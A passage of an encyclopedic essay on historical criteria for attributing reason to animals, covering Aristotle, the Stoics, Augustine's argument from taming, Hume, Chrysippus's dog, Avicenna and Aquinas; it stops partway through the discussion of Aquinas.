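# Criteria for attributing reason to animals and machines, and whether they are circular

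## What reason meant and what a criterion for it must do

Philosophers have asked since antiquity whether only human beings have reason, and how anyone could tell. Reason (Greek *logos*, Latin *ratio*) is roughly the capacity to infer, to grasp universals (to think of horses in general as well as of this horse) and to act on grounds, though philosophical schools have defined it differently. Nobody can observe it directly in another being, so people have argued from signs: mastery over other creatures, clever action, speech, success in experiments and, most recently, the conversation of machines. A criterion is a sign that people take to settle the question or to count towards an answer. Most of the criteria come from human beings, who keep their rank and their use of animals if no other being is judged to have reason. Critics have therefore long suspected that the criteria are self-serving,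 circular or both.

### Aristotle's three souls

The vocabulary of the debate comes largely from Aristotle. By "soul" he meant whatever makes a body alive, not a separate thing inside it. In *De Anima* (*On the Soul*, about 350 BC), he wrote that if an eye were an animal, sight would be its soul, and that an eye that has lost its sight is an eye only in name. Asking what kind of soul a living thing has therefore means asking what it can do. Plants feed, grow and reproduce. Animals also sense, at least by touch, and because whatever senses feels pleasure and pain, they have appetites too. Many animals also move about. A few living things, humans and possibly others like them or above them, can also calculate and think.

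Aristotle counted five of these powers. They form a series in which each contains the ones before it, as a square potentially contains a triangle. Karl Steel recounts in *On the Unsuitability of Human Dogs* that medieval scholars worked with three souls: the vegetative soul of plants, the sensitive soul that animals have in addition, and the rational soul, which they reserved for humans and purely spiritual beings.

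Aristotle's denial of reason to other animals depends on his account of belief. He argued that to hold an opinion is to believe it, to believe is to be convinced, and conviction requires the "discourse of reason". Many animals have imagination, in the sense that things appear to them in one way or another, but he held that none has belief. He presented this as something one simply finds to be so, and he cited no observation of animals in the passage to support it. Richard Sorabji, a historian of ancient philosophy, suggests that the thought came from Plato, who had described belief as the outcome of a silent debate that the soul holds with itself. On Sorabji's reading in *Intentionality and Physiological Processes*, Aristotle's complaint is that animals cannot persuade even themselves.

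Aristotle may not have held the view as firmly as textbooks suggest. Sirkel (2021), in *Porphyry on Justice towards Animals*, points out that the definition of the human as the rational animal does not appear in his logical works, where he prefers to distinguish humans by their having two feet. The classicist Stephen Newmyer, whom she cites, finds that Aristotle credits animals in the zoological works with mental capacities that he denies them in the ethical and political ones. The later Platonist Porphyry counted Aristotle among those who allowed animals a share of reason.

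### What perception had to do instead

Anyone who denies that animals have reason and belief has to explain how they manage without them. A dog following a scent goes the right way, so it must in some manner take the scent to lie in that direction. This is more than registering a smell, because it connects the scent with a direction, as a sentence connects a subject with a predicate. Plato had limited perception to bare qualities such as whiteness and assigned the rest to reasoning and belief. Sorabji argues that Plato could do this because he let the lower, unreasoning parts of the soul have beliefs, which Aristotle had ruled out.

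Aristotle therefore expanded perception to include movement, rest, shape, size, number and unity, as well as the differences between qualities. Animals can also perceive facts, as when a lion perceives that the ox is near. To distinguish perceptual appearances from beliefs, he used the example of the sun, which looks a foot across even to someone convinced that it is larger than the inhabited earth. If an appearance can persist against a belief, it is not itself a belief, and an animal can have appearances without beliefs. He also gave animals memory and a little of what he called experience, which builds up from many memories. Caston (2011), in *Aristotle on Perceptual Content*, differs from Sorabji on details but agrees that the behaviour of most animals, as Aristotle understood it, requires more than sensing hot and cold, wet and dry.

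The Stoics, the school that Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, likewise denied animals reason and belief. They understood reason a little differently, as a collection of general conceptions that humans lack at birth and acquire through experience, but that animals never acquire. Yet the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius reports in *Vitae philosophorum* that Chrysippus, the school's most important early systematiser, held that every animal is conscious of its own constitution. The Stoic Hierocles added that a frog is aware of how far it has to leap. Seneca denied that animals feel anger, which in his view requires rational assent to the appearance of an injustice, but he accepted that they have a muddled appearance and react to it involuntarily.

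Sorabji takes such passages to show that the Stoics enlarged the content of animal perception as much as Aristotle had. Other scholars, including Michael Frede, Brad Inwood, and A. A. Long and David Sedley, read the Stoics as granting appearances with the form "that such-and-such is the case" only to humans, partly because the Stoics denied that animals have concepts. Sorabji answers that a person can see a building as eight-sided without having the concept of eight, perhaps without being able to count, and that we may be able to put into words how things appear to a frog even though the frog cannot. This reply shows that the Stoics could have granted such appearances to animals, but the evidence on whether they did comes from a handful of texts, several of them reports by outsiders.

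Either way, expanding what counted as perception made it harder for later writers to find signs of reason. If an animal can perceive where its prey is and how far to jump, then tracking and jumping are poor evidence that it reasons. A lower explanation is one that accounts for clever behaviour without appealing to reason. Perception was the lower explanation here, and later writers would add instinct, habit and cueing. The more behaviour a lower explanation can cover, the less is left that only reason could explain.

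### Why the answer mattered

Sorabji believes that Aristotle's interest in the matter was mainly scientific, and Newmyer writes that the Stoics gave an essentially biological view a moral dimension. They derived justice from *oikeiosis* (usually translated "appropriation"), the process by which a person extends to others the attachment he feels towards his own family. Because this process depends on shared reason, it can reach every human being, however distant, but not animals, which the Stoics held to have no reason. Animals therefore fall outside justice altogether, and nothing a human does to them is either just or unjust. Diogenes Laertius, citing Chrysippus and Posidonius, reports the doctrine that there can be no question of right between humans and animals "because of their unlikeness". The school's opponents also had to answer the dilemma, recorded in Plutarch's *De sollertia animalium*,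 that if animals have reason, we must give up either justice or our means of living.

In *Animal Minds and Human Morals*, Sorabji (1995) summarized the Stoic position in his own words as "They don't have syntax, so we can eat them." By his account, in a passage quoted in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* (1994), the Stoics retreated under pressure to the claim that animals at least lack syntax. Sorabji thinks the question of animal syntax has great scientific interest but no moral relevance at all. His summary is a caricature in one respect, since it omits *oikeiosis*, the step that was supposed to take the argument from a fact about minds to the conclusion that we may eat animals.

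The sentence is part of Sorabji's larger thesis that Aristotle's denial of reason to animals caused a crisis in both the philosophy of mind and ethics, and that Latin Christianity, chiefly through Augustine, took over the anti-animal half of a much more even debate. Stephens (1995), reviewing *Animal Minds and Human Morals*, notes that the dissenters Sorabji discusses include Aristotle's own successor Theophrastus, who said that animals do reason, and Strato, the next head of the school, who held that perceiving already involves thinking. Stephens also complains that Daniel Dombrowski had covered much of the same material in 1984. The *Bryn Mawr* reviewer's more interesting reservation is that the Stoics who excluded animals also insisted on a single community of all human beings, with no distinction between masters and slaves. The reviewer wonders whether that idea in some sense required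 the low view of animals. If so, the wish to go on eating meat was not the Stoics' only possible motive for holding that view.

### Definition and criterion

A definition of reason states what reason is, while a criterion is a means of telling whether a given being has it. Chemists commonly define an acid as a substance that gives up protons, but a pupil recognises one because litmus paper turns red. The pupil can use the paper without knowing the definition, and a faulty batch of paper would not make the definition wrong. The same distinction applies to minds. Aristotle held that one must ask what a thing does before asking what enables it to do so, and an observer of animals has only their behaviour as evidence.

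Much of the dispute over whether animals have reason has been about how to define it. Steel lists abilities that medieval thinkers considered unique to the rational soul, including working through syllogisms, mastering one's desires, using language, solving practical problems in new ways and conceiving universals. A creature might have one of these abilities and lack the rest. Porphyry, writing against the Stoics, tried to show that every soul with sense and memory is rational, which would include nearly all animals. G. Fay Edwards argues, though Sirkel disagrees, that Porphyry was only turning the Stoics' own theory against them and himself identified reason with complete and accurate knowledge of Plato's forms, the unchanging originals of which the things we perceive are imperfect copies. Sirkel observes that one may wonder whether many humans would count as rational by that standard. Two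 people who define reason differently could agree about everything a dog does and still disagree about whether it has reason, and observing the dog further would not settle the disagreement.

Once the definition is fixed, a criterion for reason can state a sufficient condition or a necessary one. Meeting a sufficient condition shows that a being has reason. Giving grounds for a choice might be such a condition, but a being that gives none may still have reason, since it may be asleep, shy or unable to speak. Failing a necessary condition shows that a being lacks reason. Aristotle held that among mortal beings whatever calculates also senses, so a plant, which senses nothing, cannot calculate. An oyster does sense, but that doesn't show whether it has reason. It is easy to confuse the two kinds of condition, for example by treating an animal's failure to do something that only a reasoner could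 do as proof that it lacks reason.

Real signs are seldom conclusive, but the distinction can still be stated in terms of probability. Let R stand for "has reason" and E for "shows the sign". Seeing the sign multiplies the odds that the being has reason by P(E|R)/P(E|not R), and finding it missing multiplies them by P(not E|R)/P(not E|not R). Suppose that 30 in 100 beings with reason show a certain sign, and 1 in 100 beings without reason do. The sign's presence then multiplies the odds by 30, while its absence multiplies them by about 0.7. If instead 99 in 100 beings with reason show the sign and 70 in 100 without reason do, its presence multiplies the odds by only about 1.4, but its absence divides them by 30. A good lower explanation of a behaviour weakens it as evidence of reason by raising P(E|not R), the probability that a being without reason would show it.

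A criterion helps only if people can check for the sign before they know whether the animal or machine has reason. Litmus paper would be useless if people had to know that a liquid was an acid before they could see whether the paper had turned red.

### Circular and self-serving criteria

A criterion for reason is circular by definition if "reason" means whatever the favoured party has. A club would be reasoning in the same way if it claimed that its members had more merit than other people, but defined merit as whatever its members have. Outsiders could then gain merit only by joining, and no fact about them could change that.

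A shrewder committee might look for a test that every member passes and most applicants fail, settle on knowledge of the club's old songs, and publish the scores as proof that members have more merit. The scores are genuine, and an outsider could in principle learn the songs. But the committee picked the test because it separated the two groups, so it learns nothing new when the scores separate them. Circularity by calibration occurs when people choose a criterion because humans pass it and others fail, and then cite it as proof that humans and the others differ.

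A criterion is self-serving if people adopt or keep it because they benefit from the result. The committee might insist on the songs because, with fewer members, each gets a larger share of the wine cellar. That would make the committee an interested judge, a person or body that gains or loses by its own verdict.

Calling a criterion self-serving is a claim about why someone holds it, which requires evidence about the judge, while calling it circular is a claim about how it is supported, which requires examining the reasoning. Either claim can be true without the other. Strong swimmers who want the lifeguards' jobs for themselves may campaign for a swimming test, but the test is still a sensible way to choose lifeguards. A stranger who gains nothing from the club may define merit as what its members have, and his definition is as empty as theirs. Bringing in a disinterested judge would answer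 the complaint about the swimmers but wouldn't fix the stranger's definition.

In the third century AD, Porphyry made two separate complaints against the Stoics. The first was about their motives. He attributed their denial of reason in animals to self-love. The second, as Sirkel reconstructs it, was that anyone who concludes that animals have no reason because they lack human reason has built "human" into the meaning of "rational", and so has assumed the conclusion. He could cite the Stoics' own belief that the gods are rational as a counterexample, since the gods are not human.

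## Mastery as evidence: Augustine's argument from taming animals

About a century after Porphyry wrote against the Stoics, Augustine of Hippo (354–430), a North African bishop whose work shaped Latin Christianity, proposed a sign of reason that anyone could observe. People tame animals but animals never tame people, and he inferred from this that humans have reason and beasts do not. He made this argument from mastery in *De libero arbitrio* (*On Free Choice of the Will*), a dialogue with his friend Evodius that he began about 388 (English translation by Mark Pontifex, 1955).

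### What the argument was for

The dialogue opens with Evodius asking whether God is the cause of evil. Augustine answers that people do wrong through their own will, and he spends much of the first book arguing that nothing else could make them do it. Part of his argument is that the better part of a human being ought to rule the worse, so he has to establish which part is better. He asks Evodius whether he is certain that he is alive, and then whether being alive is different from knowing it. Evodius says that nobody could know he was alive without being alive, but he can't tell whether everything alive knows that it is.

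Augustine replies that he wishes Evodius knew, instead of merely believing, that beasts lack reason, because they could then move on. As it is, they need an argument, and his runs in seven steps:

1. People often tame beasts, and they subdue the beast's soul as well as its body, so that it serves a human will by a kind of sense and by habit.
2. No beast, however fierce, large or sharp-sensed, could set about subduing a human being in the same way, though many could kill one by force or by stealth.
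3. Many beasts surpass humans in strength and in other powers of the body.
4. So whatever lets humans command beasts lies in the soul and not in the body.
5. Beasts have souls too, so it cannot simply be the possession of a soul.
6. So human souls have something that the souls of beasts lack, and for want of it beasts are subject to humans.
7. This something is plainly no small thing, and there is no better name for it than reason.

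In the dialogue, Augustine puts forward the first three steps and asks whether the advantage is what people usually call reason or understanding. Evodius replies with the other four. Augustine is delighted to settle in two exchanges a problem he had feared would take as long as everything they had discussed so far. He then adds that to know something is to perceive it by reason, so whoever knows that he is alive has reason. Beasts have no reason, so they do not know that they are alive.

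Augustine uses taming again a little later. He and Evodius have agreed that a person is wise when his mind rules his passions, and that most people are fools. Augustine asks how anyone can tell that a fool has a mind if it isn't in charge. His evidence is the people who tame animals. Evodius thinks it ridiculous to call tamers, shepherds, herdsmen and charioteers wise, but Augustine says they do things nobody could do without a mind. So a mind can be present without ruling, which Augustine needs for his claim that a mind gives way to passion only by its own choice.

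Peter Huff, in *From Dragons to Worms*, takes the passage as a sign that Augustine doubted whether taming animals shows human pre-eminence, since the people who do it are typically "fools". This probably reads too much into the word. Augustine means someone ruled by his passions, and his point depends on taming being good evidence of a mind, though not of wisdom. Still, it is odd that he uses the work of a small group, whom the two friends look down on, as evidence for the pre-eminence of the whole species, including philosophers who have never tamed an animal.

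### The same thought elsewhere in Augustine

Augustine returned to taming in *Eighty-Three Different Questions*, a collection of answers he gave his companions over the following years. Question 13 asks what proof there is that humans surpass beasts. He replies that many things show our superiority in reason, but one is obvious to everybody: humans can tame beasts, while beasts cannot tame humans. He leaves out the steps about strength and souls. Huff collects some of the other signs that Augustine mentions in later works, including upright posture, the invention of languages, the ability to imitate animal cries, and ingenious devices for catching and killing animals.

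Augustine also had a scriptural reason to connect mastery with the mind. In a single verse of Genesis, God decides to make humans in his image and to give them dominion over the animals. In a passage of the *Literal Commentary on Genesis* that Karl Steel quotes in *On the Unsuitability of Human Dogs*, Augustine locates God's image in the part of human nature that surpasses the beasts, which he calls reason, mind, intelligence "or whatever we wish to call it". He does the same in *City of God*, where the image is in the part by which a human being rises above what he shares with beasts. In *Confessions*, he connects dominion itself to the mind, reading human rule over fish, birds and cattle as a figure for the power to judge all things, which people do by the discernment of the mind. Someone who read Genesis this way would expect mastery and reason to go together before observing any animals.

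Augustine gives his fullest account of what beasts have instead of reason in *The Greatness of the Soul*, another dialogue with Evodius from about the same time. Evodius brings up the dog in Homer's *Odyssey* that recognises Ulysses on his return after twenty years. Recognising someone looks like knowing him, and if knowledge requires reason, the dog seems to have reason. Augustine answers that the dog had sensation, not knowledge. He says that many animals have keener senses than ours, and that the great power of habit enables those senses to pick out whatever gives the animal pleasure. He compares these animals to infants, who, precisely because they are still far from reason, easily distinguish their own nurse's touch and cannot bear the smell of other women.

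Terka (2017), in *Man's Animality in the Light of St. Augustine's Philosophical Works*, connects the passage with the "inner sense" that Augustine describes in the second book of *On Free Choice of the Will*. Through this sense an animal feels both the things it senses and its own sensing, and so seeks some things and avoids others. Augustine thus allowed that a beast feels that it feels, but denied that it knows that it lives. The difference between this feeling and this knowledge is small, and he relies on the argument from mastery to show that beasts have only the feeling.

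Augustine's account of Ulysses's dog also helps to explain why beasts can be tamed. In step 1, a tamed beast serves "by a kind of sense and by habit", the same two things he credits to the dog. A creature governed by sense and habit will obey anyone who controls what it enjoys and fears for long enough. In the same passage, Augustine says that a human soul can use reason and knowledge to draw back from the body as far as it is able. If he is right, humans have some means of resisting that kind of control that beasts lack.

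### A name for the difference, or an explanation of it

Evodius asks what better name there could be than reason, and the *Literal Commentary* adds "whatever we wish to call it". Both phrases suggest that "reason" may be only a label for whatever gives humans mastery over beasts. On that reading, the argument is circular by definition, because saying that beasts lack reason would only repeat that they lack whatever gives humans that mastery. Steps 1 to 6, if they are sound, would still show some difference between human souls and those of beasts.

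Augustine cannot treat "reason" as just a label for whatever humans have and oxen lack, because he goes on to say that knowledge is perception through reason and concludes that beasts do not know they are alive. The fact that humans can command an ox does not imply that the ox is unaware of its own life. His conclusion requires that what humans have and oxen lack is the capacity for knowledge. Step 7 has to support this factual claim.

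On the more charitable reading, step 7 is an inference to the best explanation, in which one accepts the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the observations. This version is not circular, because anyone can see who tames whom without first deciding who has reason. Reason, in the full sense of inferring and acting on grounds, also explains taming rather well, since someone who breaks in a horse has to work out what frightens it, plan several weeks ahead and change the plan when it fails.

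The strength of an inference to the best explanation depends on how much better that explanation is than the alternatives, and Augustine considers very few alternatives. Step 3 rules out strength and some other bodily powers, but not every bodily advantage, since humans also have hands. The Greek philosopher Anaxagoras had already suggested that humans are the most intelligent animals because they have hands, to which Aristotle replied that they have hands because they are the most intelligent. Humans also inherit equipment and methods. A person who had never seen a bridle, or met anyone who had, would probably do badly with a wild horse, mostly because he would lack other people's discoveries.

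Another explanation appears in Augustine's text, a page after the argument. He lists some traits that beasts do not share with humans but that do not make humans better, such as joking, the love of praise and, in the Latin, *affectatio dominandi*, the urge to dominate. Pontifex translates this as "ambition", so an English reader may miss its bearing on step 2. If beasts have no wish to rule, we should not expect them to tame anybody, however intelligent they are. The urge cannot be the whole explanation, because a wolf that wanted to rule people would still need some way of doing it. But it accounts for part of the evidence that Augustine credits to reason, and he says that the urge makes people wretched when reason does not control it.

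The step from a difference in reason to a complete lack of it is weaker still. A chess grandmaster can beat a beginner in every game, but the beginner still knows how to play chess. If beasts had some reason but much less than humans, humans would tame them and not the reverse, which is what people observe. Suppose that 99 in 100 species with a little reason would fail to master human beings, and that all species with none would fail. Seeing a species fail then multiplies the odds that it has some reason by 0.99, which barely changes them. The argument from mastery gives fair support to the claim that humans have more reason than oxen, but almost none to the claim Augustine needs, which is that oxen have no reason at all.

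### Machines for dominating

Steel attacks the inference more directly, arguing that nothing necessarily connects dominating animals with having a rational soul, and that "we simply may be machines perfected for dominating others." He adds that being dominated is not a sure sign that a creature lacks such a soul, since self-awareness may well be compatible with being domesticated. He imagines a "Bizarro Augustine" who observes an ornery horse and concludes that it has something in it that refuses domination, whether we call that reason, mind, intelligence, or something else.

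Augustine's best reply begins by giving up the claim that his conclusion follows necessarily, which an inference to the best explanation does not require. He can then ask what a machine for dominating animals would have to do. Taming differs from overpowering in that it must suit the animal. A hawk, an elephant and a sheepdog each need different handling, and a method that works on one horse may ruin another. A machine with a fixed routine would fail on the first unfamiliar animal. If it could instead work out what the animal wanted, try something, notice that it had failed and try something else, it would be inferring and acting on grounds, whatever it was made of. Steel's machine would then have reason, or a good part of it.

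This reply is an effective objection to the word "machine", but it gives Augustine less than he wants. Steel's rational soul is something immaterial that enables living machines to originate their own actions. Augustine needs something close to it, because his argument has to end in free choice and moral responsibility, and ingenuity with horses does not establish either. The reply also changes the evidence. If the proof of reason lies in the noticing and adjusting that people do when they tame animals, then it matters very little that they succeed in mastering them. An animal that noticed and adjusted in the same way while hunting or escaping from its owner would have produced the same kind of evidence.

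Steel thinks that Augustine was not really trying to construct a compelling argument. On his reading, Augustine wanted to skip ahead to human difference by reminding his readers of human superiority, because we can be certain that humans dominate animals, but not that human thought is unique. The dialogue partly supports this, since Augustine says outright that Evodius already believes the conclusion, and the stated aim is to understand what both men already hold on faith. But a suspect motive does not make an argument bad. Evodius makes a similar point in the same book when he says that a law against carrying off women, even for marriage, would not be bad just because a tyrant took a bribe to make it.

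### Parasites, ants, slaves and horses

If one-way mastery is a sign of reason, it should also be one when neither party is human. The lancet liver fluke is a parasite that spends part of its life in ants and part in grazing animals. When the evening turns cool, the fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass and clamp its jaws on the tip, where a sheep is likely to swallow them both. The fluke controls a much stronger animal that never controls it, but nobody credits the fluke with reason.

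Augustine could answer that the fluke interferes with the ant's nervous system from inside, whereas a tamer works from outside, through the animal's senses and habits. An observer can check this without any theory of the fluke's mind. That makes it a better answer than saying that the fluke has no will for the ant to serve, which would require the observer to know something about the fluke's mind before applying the criterion, and a criterion is meant to avoid this.

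Ants that keep aphids come closer to taming. They stroke the aphids with their antennae to obtain the sugary liquid that aphids excrete, drive off predators and, in some species, bite off the aphids' wings. The stroking works through the aphids' senses. But an ant is stronger than an aphid, so its mastery can be explained without an advantage in its soul. A newly hatched cuckoo is weaker than the reed warblers that raise it. It is blind, naked and unable to feed itself, but its begging induces them to feed it until it is several times their size. Biologists explain this by instinct. So a weaker animal can master a stronger one by acting on its senses, without being mastered in return and without using reason.

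A cuckoo, though, can do this only to a few kinds of bird and only in one way. Augustine says that humans can command *many* beasts, and this may be the best part of his evidence, since it is hard to see how one instinct could cover horses, hawks and elephants. But his conclusion covers every beast, and people have not tamed them all. Nobody has tamed a great white shark, for example, and sharks do not tame people either, so there is no one-way mastery between them to explain.

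The case of slaves is more awkward, because it comes from the same book. Before discussing animals, Augustine asks about a slave who kills his master for fear of torture. Evodius says that the law rightly punishes the slave, who acted knowingly and deliberately. Augustine objects that the slave wanted only to live without fear, which is a good thing to want, and Evodius begins to think the punishment unjust. Augustine then leads him away from this view by asking whether the slave wanted to be rid of his fear in order to indulge his passions. Neither of them doubts that the slave has reason, and the whole exchange assumes that he can deserve blame.

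Yet his master ruled him much as a tamer rules an ox, through fear and habit, and the slave may well have been the stronger man. Killing the master does not distinguish him from the ox, because step 2 grants that beasts can kill people too. Augustine, who did not share Aristotle's view that some people are slaves by nature, could say that a slave might one day command his master and an ox never will. That is true of human beings in general, but a great many slaves died without having commanded anyone. The criterion gives the right result for them only if slaves and masters are counted as one species and what some members do is taken as evidence about all. Infants meet the criterion in the same way, although Augustine himself calls them far from reason.

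Someone who divided people into Roman masters and their slaves would find an almost perfect record of one-way mastery and could conclude that slaves had no reason. Nothing in Augustine's argument rules out that grouping. Augustine did see that price is a poor guide to rank. Huff points to his remark in *City of God* that a horse often costs more than a slave, which Augustine uses to distinguish a thing's value to a buyer from its place in the order of nature. But Augustine did not apply the same caution to inferring rank from command.

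Augustine could fairly reply to Steel's example of the ornery horse that refusing to be ridden takes only strength and fright, and that the horse makes no attempt to ride the man. If being untameable were a sign of reason, zebras, which people have never managed to turn into dependable farm animals, would have more of it than horses. But if resistance is no evidence of reason, it is hard to see why submission should be evidence against it, and taming a horse then gives us no evidence about its mind.

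### Hume's weak rational species

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the relation of ruler and ruled in very similar terms but drew a different conclusion. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines a rational species living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment, however badly they provoked it. Hume thinks humanity would bind people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not, and the creatures could own nothing except by permission. Their dealings with humans would be "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other", rather than society, which requires some degree of equality.

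Augustine observed absolute command and servile obedience between people and their cattle, and took them as evidence that the cattle lacked reason. Hume describes the same relation between people and creatures that he stipulates have reason. An observer who saw only who obeyed whom could not tell the two cases apart, so the obedience cannot show whether reason is present. A defender of Augustine may reply that Hume's creatures are weaker in mind as well as in body, so superior reason still prevails. That is true, but the defender then concedes that a species can have reason and be entirely at the mercy of another that has more.

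Hume says that this is plainly the situation of humans and animals, and in the *Enquiry* he leaves it to others to determine how far animals possess reason. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he had written that hardly any truth seemed to him more evident than that beasts have thought and reason as well as men. He could leave the question open in the *Enquiry* because his account of justice there did not depend on the answer. The Stoics had tied justice to shared reason, but Hume limits it to those who are strong enough to make one another behave, so a farmer could grant his oxen as much reason as he liked and still owe them nothing more than kindness.

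Many readers have taken this as a strong objection to Hume's theory of justice, since it seems to free any sufficiently powerful oppressor from the duties of justice. Hume saw how easily people misjudge whether they are in that position. He writes that the great superiority of Europeans over American Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them, and to throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. The Europeans treated their power as proof of what kind of beings the Indians were.

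## Clever behaviour as evidence: from Chrysippus's dog to the scholastics

Philosophers have argued about clever animals since antiquity, and most of all about Chrysippus's dog. The dog is tracking its quarry when the path divides into three. It sniffs at the first path and then the second, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing.

The story goes back to the Stoic Chrysippus. His own account has not survived, and the best-known report is by Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic who wrote around AD 200. Let A, B and C stand for "the quarry took the first path", "the second" and "the third". The dog's supposed inference is then:

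- A or B or C
- not A
- not B
- therefore C

Logicians now call the two-option form of this argument (A or B; not A; therefore B) a disjunctive syllogism. Chrysippus listed it as the fifth of his "indemonstrables", arguments so plainly correct that they neither need nor allow proof. The dog has to use it twice because there are three paths.

The dog can learn only "not A" and "not B" by smell. It can't smell that there are only three ways out, which is the first premise, "A, B or C". It can't get the conclusion, "C", by smell either, because it never sniffs the third path. If it sniffed all three and followed the one that smelled of hare, it would need only perception, so the case for reasoning depends on the dog not sniffing the third path.

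### What the philosophers wanted from the dog

The story is an odd one for a Stoic to tell, since the Stoics denied that animals have reason. Floridi, in *Scepticism, Animal Rationality and the Fortune of Chrysippus' Dog*, suspects that Chrysippus only wanted a vivid illustration for students of logic. Standing where three roads meet was a Greek proverbial expression for being in doubt, and a hound is good at finding the right road. Aberdein, in *Logic for Dogs*, mentions Sorabji's suggestion that Chrysippus may have wanted to show how easily an observer could mistake an animal's handling of appearances for reasoning. In the translation Aberdein uses, the dog only "in effect reasons". Either reading would clear Chrysippus of contradicting himself, but both depend on a phrase reported by an opponent.

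Sextus used the dog against the Stoics. He argued that things appear differently to different animals and that we have no good ground for preferring how they appear to us. A Stoic would answer that humans have reason and are therefore the better judges. Sextus objected that humans are a party to this dispute, and that by Chrysippus's own account a dog shares in the logic the Stoics were so proud of. He did not have to believe that dogs reason, only to show that the Stoics could not consistently deny it. Porphyry later pointed out the same inconsistency in defence of animals.

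Philo of Alexandria, a Jewish philosopher of the early first century AD, wrote a dialogue in which a speaker called Alexander argues that animals have reason. In his example, a hound reaches a deep shaft with a trail on either side, tests both trails and jumps into the shaft without further sniffing. Philo answers that the hound has a natural capacity for this. If it were using the fifth indemonstrable, he argues, so would everyone who looks for anything, which he thinks is absurd because people seldom go through a syllogism when searching.

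Philo is right about how people search, but this does not help his case. Someone who finds no keys in two of her three coats, then picks up the third and leaves the house, has not recited any premises, but most of us would still say that she worked out where the keys were. If reasoning requires explicit steps, then most human searching is not reasoning either. If it doesn't, the dog's lack of explicit steps does not show that it isn't reasoning. Philo also based his view on his beliefs that human intelligence is an image of God's and that animals exist for the sake of rational beings.

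In Plutarch's *De sollertia animalium*, the speaker who defends the cleverness of land animals calls the logicians' testimony about the dog "false and fraudulent". He says the dog follows the track by smell and doesn't need disjunctions. He thinks dogs show their intelligence better in how they respond to things that can't be smelled or seen, and gives the example of Capparus, the watchdog at a temple of Asclepius in Athens. When a thief stole the offerings and no attendant answered the barking, the dog followed him through the night and the next day. It refused the food he offered, fawned on other travellers and barked only at him, until the people searching for the thief heard about the pair and caught up with them.

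The same speaker is more willing to credit foxes with reasoning. The Thracians, he says, send a fox ahead of them over a frozen river. It puts an ear to the ice and turns back if it hears water close beneath. He insists that this is a chain of reasoning: what makes a noise is moving, what moves is not frozen, what is not frozen is liquid, and what is liquid gives way. But a fox that had once heard water under the ice and then fallen through might turn back at the sound without any of these steps. He offers no rule for deciding when perception is enough to explain what an animal does.

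Plutarch's wider case did not depend on the dog, so he could give up that example. Earlier in *De sollertia animalium*, a speaker named Autobulus argues that animals have weak or imperfect reason rather than none. He points out that we call a sheep less intelligent than a dog but never call one tree less intelligent than another. In his view, such comparisons make sense only among creatures that all have some understanding. *The Spectrum of Animal Rationality in Plutarch* adds that "reason" covers a very wide range for Plutarch, from contemplating eternal things down to practical judgements about what is pleasant or painful. His claim that animals have reason is therefore more modest than the same claim would be from a Stoic.

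Plutarch's explanation, that the dog follows a scent, has the merit of being testable. An experimenter could let a hare run as far as the fork and then carry it away in a closed basket, on a day when the wind blows from behind the dog. If the dog still tries two paths and rushes down the third, it isn't following a scent. Alexander's shaft, and the ditch in a version by the Roman author Aelian, look like attempts to rule out scent, though Aberdein notes that crossing a stream does not put a scent hound off the track. Even if scent were ruled out, the dog might just be in the habit of trying one path after another. Checking the last path less than the others would count against habit, and researchers look for signs of this kind in modern laboratory tests of reasoning by exclusion.

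### Avicenna's sheep

"Natural capacity" explains little unless someone can say what the capacity is and how it works. Avicenna (Ibn Sina, 980–1037), a Persian physician and philosopher who wrote mostly in Arabic, did much more than Philo to explain this. He asked how a sheep knows to run from a wolf.

A sheep can see a wolf's grey shape and smell its odour, but the wolf's hostility has no colour or smell. Since the sheep responds to the hostility, something in it must detect it. Avicenna did not think this could be the intellect, because the intellect grasps what hostility is in general, and the sheep needs only to register that this wolf means it harm. He concluded that the sensitive soul, which animals share with us, has a further power. He called this power *wahm*, which his Latin translators rendered as "estimation". It perceives features of particular things that the five senses miss,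 such as danger or friendliness, but it never grasps universals. Adamson (2012), in *Abu Bakr al-Razi on Animals*, notes that Avicenna assigned the inner senses to different ventricles of the brain, so that estimation is a bodily power like sight.

The best evidence for estimation comes from people. Steel's *On the Unsuitability of Human Dogs* gives the example of a man who gags at honey because its yellow reminds him of bile. He knows it is honey but is disgusted anyway, so something other than his reasoned judgement has attached a value to the sight. If this happens in people, we have some reason to suppose it happens in sheep. Steel also mentions the retriever that brings back a duck instead of eating it. On Avicenna's account, estimation makes the coming reward or beating seem present to the dog, so the dog doesn't have to think about the future.

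The weak point is Avicenna's claim that estimation stops at particulars. A sheep would flee every wolf it met whether each wolf set off the same alarm or the sheep had some general idea of wolves, so its flight can't show which is true. Evidence against Avicenna's limit would have to come from an animal that responds to something no single object possesses. Suppose that a dog learned to pick the odd one out of three pebbles and then, with no further training, picked the odd one out of three smells. It would be difficult to explain the dog's success by a power that perceives only the harm or good in the thing in front of it, because being the odd one out is not a look, a smell or a danger.

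### Aquinas's hound and the clock

Thomas Aquinas (about 1225–1274), the most influential of the scholastics (the philosophers and theologians of the medieval universities), discusses the dog in his *Summa Theologiae*. Each article of that work begins with objections to the view he defends and ends with his replies. In the article *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals*, the third objection describes a hound that loses a stag at a crossroad, tries two roads by scent and takes the third without trying it, "as though he were reasoning by way of exclusion". The objector concludes that animals can choose. Aquinas states this conclusion only to reject it, though Floridi attributes it to him.

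Aquinas defines choice as taking one thing in preference to another, and he concludes that a being can choose only if its appetite is open to more than one thing. In his view, the human will is fixed on the good in general but open as to which particular good to pursue. An animal has only a sensitive appetite, which nature has fixed on particular things. When a sheep eats one grass and leaves another, it isn't choosing, just as fire doesn't choose to go up instead of down.

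Aquinas explains the orderliness of the hound's behaviour by comparing the hound to arrows and machines. An arrow flies straight at its target as if it had reason to direct it, but the reason is the archer's. Clocks and all the other engines people build likewise move in an order their makers gave them. Aquinas holds that natural things are related to God's art as artificial things are to human art. The hound's behaviour therefore shows the reason of God, who gave the hound its inclinations. As evidence that animals don't reason themselves, Aquinas says that all animals of the same nature invariably act in the same way.

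The argument depends on this last remark. Aquinas believed that God made human beings too, so the comparison with clocks would explain the order in human acts just as well. The hound's uniformity must therefore be what sets it apart, and there are two difficulties with that.

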